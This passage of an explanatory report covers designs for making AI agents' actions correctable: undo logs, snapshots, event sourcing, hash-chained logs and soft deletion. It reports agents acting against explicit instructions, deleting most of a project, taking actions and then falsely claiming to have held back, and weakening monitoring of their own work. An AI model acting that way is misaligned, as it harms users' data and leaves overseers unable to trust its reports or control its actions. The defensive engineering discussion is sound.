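Several coding agents now have an undo function. OPENDEV, the open-source agent that Bui built, has two. The first is an operation log. Before one of the agent's file tools creates, changes or deletes a file, OPENDEV saves the earlier content along with the file's location, the time and an identifier. The undo command removes the latest operation from the log and reverses it. The log keeps only the 50 most recent operations. Bui has not found this a limitation, since users rarely undo more than the last dozen. But an agent that runs unattended can carry out hundreds of operations before anyone checks its work, and by then the first mistake may no longer be in the log.

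The operation log doesn't record what shell commands do, so OPENDEV also keeps a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the developer's own. At each step that modifies files, it records the state of the whole project folder, and the undo command can restore individual files from these snapshots. Some filesystem changes still can't be reversed, although Bui writes that the snapshots make all of them reversible. The shadow repository skips every file that the project tells Git to ignore, which often includes password files and large data files. A scheduled clean-up removes old data after seven days. The snapshots cover only the project folder, whereas 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed did harm outside it. The repository is also in the user's home directory, where a stray shell command could delete it.

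*AgentRewind* (2026), a recovery system for agents on long tasks, has similar gaps. Rewinding does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. If there is a Git repository at the top of the agent's working folder, rewinding restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history. This affected only two of the 82 test tasks, since most had no repository. It would matter more to developers, who usually start a coding agent at the top of a repository.

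In commercial products, the default settings often limit what a rollback restores. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the database. But a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box, and even then only the development database. The production database needs a separate procedure. The agent makes checkpoints at milestones, such as a finished feature, rather than after every action. A rollback also removes everything after the checkpoint, including good work. The user can roll forward again, but once anyone makes a new change, the later checkpoints move to an alternate branch of the history.

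Most of these undo functions remove something, but YoloFS adds to the record. When the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes and marks the jump in its journal. The user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can return to the abandoned state if going back was the mistake.

### How far the model's judgment can help

The shop needs to replace its old tools because models do not reliably stop before a harmful action. Developers write instructions telling them to stop, but these often fail. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction, and sometimes it acknowledged the rule before breaking it. In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context when the software shortened a long conversation, a problem that improving the model's judgment would not fix. Bui found that rules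 given at the start of a session become less effective after 30 or more tool calls, and that a short reminder just before the decision works better.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well agents judge when to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs only in one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a failed safety check, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent earns the point only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

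The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, with Claude Opus 4.7 just behind at 59.4%. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of the tasks where they should not act.

| What the agent did when it should have held back | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, without taking the action | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action, but did not explain that anything was wrong | 17.8% |
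| Went ahead as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last row is small, but it covers 115 runs in which a user who read only the agent's message would believe that nothing happened. In a related failure, the agent acts first and finds the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three called a tool to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account had too little money.

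The models were no more careful when a mistake would change data. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing data and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. So a shop can't assume that a model will use its delete tool more carefully than its search tool.

Newer models than these are available, and some may do much better, but models that improved at acting have not always improved at holding back. Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Even a very good model would make some errors. If an agent met 200 such situations a week and handled 99% of them correctly, the shop would still have two wrong actions a week to deal with.

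Tools that correct instead of erasing let an agent fix mistakes it notices only after acting. If an agent notices a contradiction just after cancelling a flight, and the tool has deleted the booking, it can't get the booking back. If the tool had voided the booking and held the seat for an hour, the agent could have reversed the cancellation. The YoloFS test also suggests this, since Claude Code recognized most of the hidden damage once it could see the effects, and could still undo it.

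### What correcting tools cost

Keeping every change to text takes little storage. If the shop's agent changed 2,000 notes a day and each event took up one kilobyte, a year of changes would come to about 730 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Large files can take up a lot of space when the system stores a full copy of every version, and copy-on-write helps in that case.

Snapshots also take time, though very little in a good implementation. *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves an agent's state, took a snapshot after each tool call in nine system-administration tasks and added 1% to the running time. Full snapshots added 20%. Few of these tasks involved heavy file work, so an agent that rewrites large datasets might slow down more. Zhong and colleagues found that YoloFS read and wrote a 1-gigabyte file within 2% of normal speed, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. The test file was already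 in the staging area, so these results exclude the time for the first copy.

The redesigned tools also require the agent to look up a version number and give a reason, and correcting a mistake takes two entries instead of the one an overwrite would take. But people may have less to do, because the shop no longer needs to approve every change in advance. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.9 user responses per task without YoloFS and 0.4 with it. It completed 98% of the tasks without YoloFS and 99% with it.

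The objection that safeguards block legitimate work applies more to checks that stop an action beforehand than to tools that make it correctable afterwards. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian had a program check each call before it ran. The checks blocked 87.5–91% of the hazardous actions, but usability on the authorized scenarios was only 75–92%. Users who are blocked too often tend to switch the protection off. Zhong and colleagues cite a user of the coding tool Cursor who disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An archiving tool would have let the agent do the clean-up while keeping the files.

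Some jobs require real deletion, such as when a disk fills up, a password is accidentally saved in a file, or old versions reach the end of the shop's retention period. The agent can request these deletions, but a separate process with its own credentials should carry them out, either on a fixed schedule or after a person approves the list of files.

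## Recording every effect in an append-only log

Each of the shop's new tools changes a table and records an event describing the change. If the table and the events conflict, someone has to decide which is correct. Under event sourcing, the events always take precedence because software computes the tables from them.

*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains the idea with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary tracker stores only the port where each ship is now. Fowler's version also records every arrival and departure as an event, and a ship's position can change only through one of these events. The program can therefore discard all the current positions and rebuild them from the events, or replay the events up to last Tuesday to see where every ship was then. This is more useful than the list of past ports, which an ordinary history would also provide.

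The practice is older than its name, event sourcing. *Whoops, I Did It Again*, a chapter of Young's (2017) *Versioning in an Event Sourced System* (Leanpub), traces it to the mainframe systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Helland (2007), in *Accountants Don't Use Erasers*, noted that a database's transaction log keeps each record as it was before and after a change. Much of the practical advice comes from Greg Young, a programmer who worked on trading and betting systems. In the same book, he argues that nobody should ever edit an event, because the programs that have already read it would not receive the change.

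### From a request to a new state

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to change a delivery address. The change takes four steps:

1. The agent sends a request to the program that runs the tools. The request gives the customer's number, the version of the record that the agent has read, the new address and a reason.
2. The tool program works out the customer's current record from the log and checks the request against it. If the version is out of date or the agent may not change addresses, the agent gets an error and the record stays as it was.
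3. If the request passes, the tool program appends an "address changed" event to the log, with the next number in the sequence.
4. The programs that maintain projections read the new event and update them.

A projection is a view of the current state, computed from the log. The warehouse might use one that lists every customer's address, while the manager uses another that counts address changes per day. A program can replace a wrong projection, or build a new one, by reading the log from the beginning.

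The tool program can refuse a request, but an event has already happened, so every projection has to account for it. Step 2 only checks that the request is allowed. If the agent misheard the street name, the request will pass and the log will contain a wrong address.

In many systems, step 4 happens a moment after step 3. An agent that checks its work immediately could read the old address, conclude that the change had failed and send it again. Overeem, Spoor and colleagues interviewed 25 engineers about such systems for *An empirical characterization of event sourced systems and their schema evolution* (2021). One called this delay the biggest hurdle for newcomers. Four avoided it by saving the event and updating the projection in a single database transaction. That makes a system harder to scale to heavy traffic, but this drawback matters little for a shop with one agent.

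Programmers call the computation behind a projection a fold. If *S*ₙ is the state after *n* events and *e*ₙ is the latest event, then

*S*ₙ = *f*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

The function *f* takes the previous state and one event and returns the next state. Applying *f* to each event in order, starting from an empty state *S*₀, gives the current state. Stopping at event 400 gives the state just after that event. This works only if *f* depends only on its two inputs. If it also read the clock or looked up a price on a website, two runs over the same log could give different results.

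In the earlier example of a mistaken refund of 540 dollars instead of 54, the state needs to include both the amount the shop has kept and the amount the customer owes it.

| Event | What *f* does | Kept | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer pays 540 | Adds 540 to the money kept | 540 | 0 |
| 2. Agent refunds 540 | Subtracts 540 from the money kept | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Correction of event 2: the refund should have been 54 | Adds the difference, 486, to the money owed | 0 | 486 |
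| 4. Customer repays 486 | Moves 486 from owed to kept | 486 | 0 |

The final 486 dollars is what the shop should have kept, 540 minus 54. Event 3 is a correction that records that the refund was wrong and by how much. It does not reverse the refund, because no money has come back yet. If the customer refuses to pay, event 4 will be a write-off instead, and both figures will end at zero.

If the agent had refunded the correct 54 but a software bug had recorded 540, only the log would be wrong, as in the bookkeeper's case. The shop would then reverse event 2 and record a refund of 54, so the money kept would go from 0 back to 540 and then to 486. The log looks the same in both cases, so someone has to check the payment in the card company's records before choosing a correction.

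### What each event has to contain

The table below lists the fields an agent's event needs if someone is to correct it later, using the address change as an example.

| Field | Example | Why a later correction needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 6120 | The correction has to name the event it corrects |
| Time | Happened and recorded on 3 March at 14:02 | It shows what came before the mistake and what came after |
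| Actor | The customer-service agent, with its model version and conversation number | The same actor may have made the same mistake elsewhere |
| Authority | The rule that lets the agent change addresses when no order is open | It shows whether the agent broke a rule or the rule was too loose |
| Inputs | Customer 2204, version 7, "41 Elm Road", "customer has moved" | Comparing them with the conversation shows where the error came in |
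| Result | Accepted as version 8 | It shows whether the change happened; for a refund, it holds the card company's reference number |
| Prior value | "14 Elm Road" | The tool writes it back |
| Corrected event | Empty here; 6120 in the event that corrects this one | It keeps a reader from mistaking the correction for ordinary business |

An event that reaches the log late needs two times, one for when it happened and one for when it was recorded. If an employee refunds a customer in cash on Friday and enters the refund on Monday, a report on Friday's takings should use the Friday date, while the Monday date explains why the agent didn't know about the refund on Saturday.

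Whether a tool needs the prior value to reverse a change depends on how it records the change. Fowler compares "add $10 to Martin's account" with "set Martin's account to $110". Subtracting $10 reverses the first, but the second doesn't include the earlier balance. If the log is complete, a program could find that balance by replaying the earlier events. But the shop's log starts on the day the shop installs it, and many customers' addresses are older than that, so the tool should save the prior value every time.

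*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent system in which each event can also point to the event that caused it. These links are worth adding because a wrong address may lead to a wrong shipping charge and then to a wrong refund, and the links let someone trace all three errors.

The link from a correction to its target needs its own checks. *PROJECTMEM* rejects a replacement decision if the decision it names does not exist, but two replacements can name the same decision, and both then remain in force. In the shop, if the agent and an employee both corrected the refund above, the state would show the customer owing 972 dollars instead of 486. The tool program should therefore refuse a second correction of the same event and point to the first.

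Once the shop has found one mistake, it has to look for others like it. Leanpub's chapter on mistakes recommends building a temporary projection to do this. The shop could use one to list every refund in which the agent paid back a whole order after the customer had returned only part of it. A person can then check the list and try out the corrections on the projection before appending any to the log.

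The inputs should not include passwords or access tokens, since an append-only log would keep them for good. Customers' addresses have to go in, so the shop should encrypt them with a key it can destroy later.

### Replaying the log without repeating its effects

A program that rebuilds a projection rereads every old event, including every refund. If the code that handles a refund event also calls the card company, rebuilding last year's figures will pay all of last year's refunds again, because the card company can't tell that the calls come from a replay.

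Fowler's remedy is to send every outside call through a gateway, a small component that drops calls during a replay. A simpler design keeps outside calls out of *f*. The tool program calls the card company once and records the response, so *f* only does arithmetic on recorded events.

Requests for information need the same treatment, though they look harmless. If the shop converts a price to euros on 5 December and replays the event on the 20th, it needs the exchange rate of the 5th. Leanpub's *General Versioning Concerns*, another chapter of Young's book, gives a similar example with sales tax. If the code multiplies each sale by the current rate, and the rate rises from 18% to 19%, the next replay will raise the tax on every past sale. The chapter recommends calculating the tax when the sale happens and storing the amount in the event. This is not always possible. Young knew of a company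 whose contract forbade it to store the credit scores it looked up, so any view that showed them could change from day to day.

In an agent, the model is another source of outside results, and it can answer the same prompt differently each time. ActiveGraph records every reply from a model or tool under a code computed from the exact request. During a replay, the system looks up the request and returns the recorded reply instead of making a new call. A strict mode runs the agent's code again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. This can help a developer discover, for example, that a function has been reading the clock.

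Replay also lets developers test changes. A developer can copy a run up to step 150, alter one setting and continue from there, without paying again for the first 149 steps. But the calls after that point are real. To avoid issuing real refunds, a developer who wants to see how the shop's agent would have behaved with a new prompt should first connect it to a test version of the refund tool.

Replaying the log after a bug fix corrects only what the shop stores. It will fix a refund total that a projection added up wrongly, but it won't bring back wrong payments the shop has already sent. Fowler notes that for those payments the gateway has to calculate the difference between what the shop sent and what it should have sent.

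### When a crash separates an effect from its record

The tool program can change an address and record the event in one database transaction, so a crash leaves either both or neither. It can't do that with a refund, because the payment happens on the card company's computers. The program can crash after the payment and before recording it, however short the gap.

If the program pays a refund before recording it, a crash between the two steps can leave the refund out of the log, and the agent may pay the 54 dollars again after the program restarts. If the program records the refund first, a crash can leave an event for a refund that was never paid, and the customer waits for money that the shop believes it has sent.

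The usual solution is to append two events to the log, "refund requested" before the program calls the card company and "refund completed" after it gets a reply. A crash in between leaves a request with no result, which is easy to search for. Until someone resolves it, the projection should show the refund as pending so that the agent doesn't start another. The program can then ask the card company whether the refund went through, or repeat the request with an identifier that prevents a second refund.

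In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental Amazon agent system of the same name that saves a record of each model call and tool call before starting it. After a crash, the next run closes whatever the crashed run left open. They add that this recovers only the conversation, so if the crash came between an outside effect and the record of its result, the outside service still has to sort out what happened.

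Logging and acting are easy to put in the wrong order. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a design for coding agents in which a separate program, the orchestrator, makes all the changes. The orchestrator is supposed to record each event before any irreversible effect, but in the paper's list of steps it writes the files first and appends the events afterwards. A crash between those two steps would leave changed files with no record in the log.

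A crash can also damage the log. *PROJECTMEM* keeps its events in a text file, one per line, and a crash during a write can leave half a line at the end. The software then won't read the log until a person repairs it. Storing the events in a database avoids this, because the database discards an unfinished write when it restarts.

### Several writers, long logs and old formats

The shop's employees can issue refunds too, not just its agent. Suppose an employee and the agent both look at the 540-dollar order and see that the shop has refunded nothing so far. The agent requests a refund of 300 dollars, and the employee requests one of 400. Each request is fine by itself, but together they would refund 160 dollars more than the customer paid.

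Event stores prevent this much as version numbers protect the shop's notes, by requiring every writer to specify its event's number. Here the agent and the employee's program both try to append event 2, and the store accepts only the first attempt. If the agent was first, the employee's program must reread the log, finds only 240 dollars left and refuses the refund of 400. Engineers call this optimistic concurrency control because nobody locks the order in advance. It protects the money only if the program appends the request before calling the card company.

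Each order usually has its own numbered sequence of events, called a stream, so that work on one order doesn't hold up another. But many event stores can append to only one stream at a time. According to Overeem and colleagues, a single request should therefore never write to two streams, because one write might succeed and the other fail.

In L3M, only one process writes each agent's log, and tools, timers and incoming messages can only put signals in that process's queue. *PROJECTMEM* has no lock between writers, and Nakajima leaves open how to coordinate writers in systems with several agents.

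Replaying a log takes longer as it grows, so a program can save snapshots, which are copies of the state at some point in the log. With a snapshot at event 990, a program that needs the state at event 1,000 has to apply only ten events. If a snapshot is lost or wrong, the program can rebuild it from the log, so nobody needs to correct it by hand. But changing what the state contains makes all the old snapshots useless. If the shop decides to track the reason for each refund, a snapshot that holds only amounts can't supply the reasons, and the program has to replay everything. According to Leanpub's chapter on versioning, snapshots are often not worth the trouble, since many systems can replay 1,000 events fast enough.

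Measurements from a coding agent support this. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports replay times for logs from 433 sessions of its agent toolkit. The longest log had 358 events and took 18.9 milliseconds to replay. At that rate, a million events would take about 53 seconds, which is too slow for checking one refund but fine for rebuilding a report overnight. But an order with its own stream will rarely have more than a few dozen events.

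Old event formats cause more trouble than the log's length. In its second year the shop may decide that every event must state the agent's authority, but the events from the first year don't. Young's rule is to leave the old events unchanged, define a second version of the event, and write a small function that converts the first version to the second as the program reads it, a technique called upcasting. Here the function should fill the missing field with "not recorded", because a plausible guess could mislead whoever investigates a mistake.

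A field whose meaning changes is worse than a missing one, because the program can't detect the change. In Young's example, a thermostat's readings jump from 27 to 80.6 degrees because someone switched it from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the shop's programmers start recording refunds in cents, a refund of 54 dollars becomes 5400, and every projection that reads the old and new events together will be wrong. They should create a new field called "amount in cents" and stop filling in the old one.

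Overeem and colleagues interviewed 25 engineers, 12 of whom used upcasting. Fourteen had copied old events into a new stream in a new format, which leaves the originals intact unless someone deletes them. Five had rewritten events in place, so readers of their logs could no longer be sure that an old entry matched what was originally recorded.

### What engineers find hard

Thirteen of the 25 engineers told Overeem and colleagues that thinking in events was completely different from thinking in current states. A programmer used to looking up a current address in an ordinary database has to learn to think about the changes that led to it. Engineers also struggled with immature tools and with projections that were slow to rebuild. One engineer scheduled rebuilds for weekends to avoid the work of making them faster.

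They had good reasons to put up with this. Many valued the log as evidence, and one said it had repeatedly saved the team from being blamed for other people's mistakes. The method can also handle large volumes, as one of the 19 systems held 1.1 billion events in 250 gigabytes. But the researchers relied on volunteers, found mostly through online groups for event sourcing, so the sample probably includes few teams that tried the method and gave up.

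Several engineers warned against adopting event sourcing too early. Events should match things that happen in the business, and a team that doesn't yet understand the business will choose the wrong ones and then have to keep them. One engineer always builds a new system without event sourcing first and switches to it when the design has settled.

The shop could use event sourcing only for orders, refunds and customer records, where the agent makes changes, and leave the product catalogue in an ordinary table. It could also keep its database as the official record and use the log only for auditing, which Fowler allows. An audit log is easier to add to an existing system, but a change can then reach the database without being logged, so a person correcting a mistake can't be sure that the log is complete.

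### What existing agent systems record

All five of the agent systems in this section keep an append-only log of some kind. They differ in what goes into it.

In ESAA, the agent cannot write to the project. It sends a proposal in a fixed format, and the orchestrator checks it, writes the files and updates a list of tasks computed from the log. Nobody can reopen a finished task. If it has a defect, an event records the problem and creates a new task to fix it. Dos Santos Filho tried the design on two projects. The first, a web page, produced 49 events, including one for each file the orchestrator wrote. For the second, a clinical dashboard with four agents, he used a shorter list of event types that left out the file writes, reasoning that a reader could infer them from the tasks. Leaving them out saves little space and makes correction harder, because a "task completed" event doesn't record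 which lines of which file changed. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the checks catch bad ones.

ActiveGraph, L3M and the OpenHands toolkit record each tool call and what the tool returned. If the shop's agent ran on one of them, the log would contain the refund request and the card company's reply. For a shell command, however, the log contains only the command and the text it printed. If a short command deletes 200 files and prints nothing, the log shows only that command.

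Before one of its file tools changes a file, L3M saves the old contents so that rewinding the agent restores them. The log keeps the abandoned steps and adds a marker showing where the agent went back to. L3M stores the saved contents in Git, which eventually deletes old data, so rewinding works only for a limited time. Rewinding cannot undo web requests or recall code that the agent has already sent to another server.

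| System | What the log holds | Effects outside the session |
|---|---|---|
| dos Santos Filho's ESAA | Tasks, proposals and, in the first trial, file writes | Project files only, and not in the second trial |
| Nakajima's ActiveGraph | Goals, model calls, tool calls and everything computed from them | The tool's reply |
| L3M, from Eisenach and colleagues | Messages, tool calls, results, permissions and budgets | The tool's reply, with old file contents saved separately |
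| *PROJECTMEM* | Problems, attempted fixes, decisions and notes | None |
| OpenHands, from Wang and colleagues | Messages, tool calls and results | The tool's reply |

Recording all this takes very little time. In the OpenHands measurements, saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. The median session needed 380 kilobytes of storage. After a crash, the software replays the log and looks for tool calls that have no result. This took 32.1 milliseconds for the longest session, according to the paper's results table.

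None of these logs would be enough for the shop, because each tracks an agent or a project rather than an order. Over a month, one order may involve three conversations with the agent, a phone call with an employee and an automatic message from the warehouse. To correct a mistake in the order, someone needs all of those events in one sequence. The tool program should keep the main log and record every change, no matter who requested it. The agent's session log is still useful because it shows why the agent acted as it did.

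### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can destroy the evidence of a mistake, even without meaning to. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the log because it is a large file full of old entries. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

Only the tool program's account, which can read and insert data but not change or delete it, should be able to add events. The agent supplies the inputs and the reason for each request, and the tool program fills in the time, the actor, the authority and the result. If the agent filled these in, the log would include any false reports it made, such as a claim that it had not taken an action when it had. The agent may read the log through a tool, which helps it find its errors.

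L3M enforces this separation unless a person has allowed the agent to run shell commands without restrictions. Only the system writes an agent's log, and the agent's file and Git tools reject operations on it. The other systems offer less protection. *PROJECTMEM*'s log is an ordinary text file in the project that anyone can edit. By default, OpenHands runs the agent and its tools in one process on the user's machine. It can save events there as files, which a shell command might be able to alter.

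It is harder to stop people with administrator rights from changing a log. Young once worked at Autotote, a company that handled bets on horse races. For bets on the winners of six races in a row, the company's computers kept each ticket's details until after the fourth race. In 2002, a colleague of Young's placed such a bet, waited for the first four results and then edited the ticket on the disk to match them. Investigators took notice when a long shot won the last race and left the altered bet as the only winner, worth $3.1 million. Young recommends disks that physically can't overwrite data, a kind of storage that some record-keeping laws also address.

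Hash chaining is a cheaper protection, though it only reveals tampering and doesn't prevent it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from some data. Changing the data changes the code, and with a good hash function nobody can find different data that gives the same one. In a chain, each event's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If someone alters event 400 in a log of 1,000 events, a program that recomputes the chain will get different hashes from *h*₄₀₀ onward. But a person who can rewrite the whole log can also replace those 601 hashes, and the altered chain will then pass the check. Deleting the last 50 events also leaves a valid chain. So the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change, such as its auditor's account. Anyone can then recompute the chain up to that point and compare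 the result with the copy. If Autotote had sent the racetrack a hash of each ticket at the time of sale, the edited bet would have failed this comparison.

ESAA instead computes a hash from the list of tasks, and a checking program rebuilds the list from the log to see whether the hashes agree. This catches a damaged or outdated list, but if someone edits an event and then rebuilds the list from the edited log, the hashes will agree again.

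Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an employee issues a refund on the card company's website, the refund bypasses the tool program, so the log has no entry for it and the chain stays intact. The shop can find such refunds the way the bookkeeper found the missing 90 dollars, by comparing its own records with the card company's statement every day. When it finds one, it should add the missing event with the date of the refund and the date someone noticed it.

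## Soft deletion and the ways it fails

The shop's archive tool removes a customer from everyday searches but keeps the full record in storage. Programmers call this soft deletion, and many systems offered it long before anyone connected an agent to them. A system with soft deletion may still let an agent delete data permanently, though a developer may assume otherwise. Whether it does depends on details that people often overlook until they need the data back.

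The term covers two mechanisms. With a deletion mark, a program fills in a date in the row instead of removing it:

| Customer | Name | Email | Deleted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2204 | Ana Ruiz | ana@example.com | |
| 2205 | Ben Cole | ben@example.com | 3 March |

Everyday queries return only rows with an empty last column, so staff see Ana Ruiz but not Ben Cole. Clearing the date restores Ben Cole's row.

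With a delayed deletion, the system accepts the request but carries it out later. Cloud companies do this with volumes, the virtual disks that hold their customers' databases. A 48-hour delay might run like this:

| Time | What happens | Can the owner recover the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | An agent deletes the volume, and the company emails the owner a restoration link | Yes |
| Friday to Sunday | The data stays in storage, but applications can't use it | Yes, through the link |
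| Sunday, 18:00 | The company removes the data | Only from a separate copy |

Nova, the part of the OpenStack cloud software that runs virtual servers, has two features called soft delete, which OpenStack's *Soft Delete and Shadow Tables* describes as unrelated. One delays a server's deletion so that an administrator can restore the server, and is off by default. The other keeps the server's database rows after it is deleted, which helps with record-keeping but can't bring back its disk.

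### Deleted rows that still have effects

A deletion mark works only if every query leaves out the marked rows. *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* is a programmer's account of a failure to do this at a ticketing company. Buyers could claim a seat for five minutes while they paid, after which a background job deleted the claim and released the seat. A software library marked the deleted claims and hid them from later queries. While moving the claims to a separate collection, the programmer removed the line that switched the library on. The job then picked up old deleted claims and released their seats, including seats that people had paid for. The company sold the same seats at a Shawn Mendes concert several times and had to refund hundreds of double bookings.

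An agent that writes its own database queries can make this mistake in any of them. If it leaves out the date condition, it may email an offer to people who closed their accounts. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent access only to a stored query that already excludes the marked rows.

Hidden rows also count towards the database's own rules. Suppose the shop allows only one customer per email address. When Ben Cole tries to register again, the database rejects the address as already in use, though staff who search for it find nothing. Hall, in *The hard truth about soft deletion*, advises developers to exclude deleted rows from such rules. Ben can then register, but restoring customer 2205 later would give two live customers the same address, so the database will refuse the restoration until a person decides which record to keep.

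Soft-deleted rows also accumulate. In *The challenges of soft delete*, Alex B recalls systems managed with Terraform, a tool that sets up computing infrastructure from written descriptions. On some of them, Terraform deleted and recreated the same records on every run, which eventually left millions of dead rows. Storing these rows is cheap, but every backup includes them, so rebuilding the database after a disaster takes longer. An agent that fixes problems by deleting and recreating records would have the same effect.

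Delayed deletion has a smaller version of this problem. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* (2026), a customer of the cloud host Railway could not install a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit.

### Records that belong together

Databases use foreign keys to enforce links between records, such as a rule that every order must belong to an existing customer. If someone deletes a customer who has orders, the database either blocks the deletion or deletes the orders too, which is called a cascade. Soft deletion triggers neither response because it only fills in a deletion date, which the database treats as an ordinary edit. *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) quotes the programmer Brandur Leach: "Foreign keys are effectively lost". A shop could therefore soft-delete a customer while its warehouse still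 ships that customer's open orders.

The opposite mistake destroys data. Hall warns about applications in which deleting a record also deletes its dependents. If the customers table has a deletion mark and the orders table does not, deleting a customer hides the customer but permanently removes their orders. Restoring the customer does not bring the orders back.

Cascading deletes in the database run regardless of soft-deletion marks. If a clean-up job permanently deletes a customer whom the shop archived years ago, a cascading foreign key can delete that customer's orders too, even if the shop meant to keep them for its accounts. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, notes that foreign keys make these cascades implicit, so a developer who reads only the application's code may miss them.

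Marking the dependents as deleted along with the parent helps, but whoever reverses the deletion has to know which ones to restore. Suppose an employee deleted a customer's duplicate order in January and the agent archived the customer in March. If the shop restores every marked order, the duplicate comes back too. Each mark should include the ID of the deletion that caused it.

Even a restoration that works as designed can be incomplete. In Apache Superset, a program for data dashboards, a dashboard's filter may depend on a data definition that someone deletes while the dashboard is archived. Restoring the dashboard then removes the filter and puts a warning in the response. An agent that checks only whether the restoration succeeded could report the whole company's sales as those of one region.

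### Restoring for the first time, or too late

Restoring a soft-deleted record can take more than clearing its deletion date, because creating it may have involved other systems. Alex B has seen restoration code that was always a buggy, partial copy of the code for creating records. The team eventually deleted that code and restored every record through the normal creation process, which also rejected old data that no longer met current rules.

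Restoring many deleted items at once can be much harder than restoring one. In April 2022, an engineering team at the software company Atlassian ran a script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites, but the team had received the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. The script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. The deletion was immediate rather than soft, but Atlassian had backups and had restored single sites before. It had never built a way to restore hundreds at once, according to its published review (Atlassian, 2022).

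The engineers' first method had about 70 steps and took 48 hours per batch. It gave each site new identifiers, which they had to update in every connected system. Restoring every site this way would have taken three weeks, so they devised a second method that kept the old identifiers. It eliminated more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site. Customers lost very little data, but some could not use their sites for up to 14 days. Atlassian now requires engineers to test the restoration before they soft-delete anything in production. For the shop, the case is a reason to restore an archived customer under the old number.

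A delayed deletion also helps only if someone notices in time. In *Deleted data*, the Railway user willykleitinho remembered two volumes the day after their deletion date and learned that the date was "a hard cutoff". Another customer, santiago-restrepo (2026), left a project idle from about February to 26 August 2026, and the subscription lapsed during that time. When the customer asked about the missing volumes in *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, Railway could offer no way to recover them, and one had held the only copy of the customer's workflows.

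Companies choose very different delays. NetApp's storage software keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, while Atlassian announced a 14-day suspension for whole sites. A 48-hour delay is too short to cover a weekend. In the timeline above, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, before the owner is back at work.

### A separate table for deleted records

Leach argued in July 2022 that marking records as deleted is not worth the trouble. Changelog's *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it* quotes the main points. Every query needs an extra condition to exclude the marked records, and a programmer who forgets it may expose data that nobody should see. Leach also argued that people don't use the feature. Leach had worked at Heroku, Stripe and a third company that all used soft deletion, and as far as Leach knew, nobody at any of them had restored a record in more than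 ten years.

Leach's alternative is to copy the row's contents to a separate table of deleted records, then actually delete the row. Willison (2022) summarizes the approach in *19th July 2022*, noting that people can still review the data and recover it by hand, and the company can easily remove whatever has passed its retention period. The live tables then contain only live rows, so queries need no extra condition, uniqueness rules don't block returning customers, and foreign keys work again.

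Alex B prefers this design too and gives code for it in the database PostgreSQL. A trigger, which is a function that the database runs automatically, copies each row before its deletion. The copy includes the table's name, the row's number, the time and the record whose deletion set off the cascade. The code keeps that first cause until the transaction ends, so if an agent deletes two customers in one transaction, the second deletion will look like a consequence of the first. One of Alex B's teams had the application make the copies instead, and bugs lost records more than once. But a trigger for deleted rows does not run when someone drops the whole table, so the agent's account must not have permission to do that.

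Others have found restoration more useful than Leach did. Alex B writes that recoveries do happen, though 99% of archived records are never read again. Hall mentions products in which users normally undo deletions as part of their work, such as by restoring a deleted branch on the code-hosting site GitHub. A commenter on Changelog's page agreed with Leach in nearly all cases, but noted that some laws forbid companies to delete data they no longer use.

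Leach's ten years of experience are also weak evidence about agents. At those companies, people and prewritten code made the deletions, whereas an agent can decide on a deletion that nobody planned. For the shop, moving deleted customers to a separate table still seems the better default, because the agent's queries can't return them by accident. Marking records as deleted is more convenient when staff restore them every week. Both methods keep the personal data, so neither is enough when a customer has a legal right to erasure.

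### What a deletion event changes

With an event log, the shop appends a "customer archived" event and leaves the customer out of the projections. If the agent archives a customer, an employee restores the record, and the agent archives it again, the log has all three events, with who did what and why. A row marked as archived would show only the latest archive date.

The event should also state what happened in the business. *Modeling discussions* says that an invoice is never deleted but cancelled, which has tax implications. The article advises against software that silently turns a delete command into a soft deletion, because this confuses people about what the system is doing. The software should reject the command and let the calling program choose the right one.

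An event log solves some of the problems with soft deletion but not others.

| Problem | With a deletion event in the log |
|---|---|
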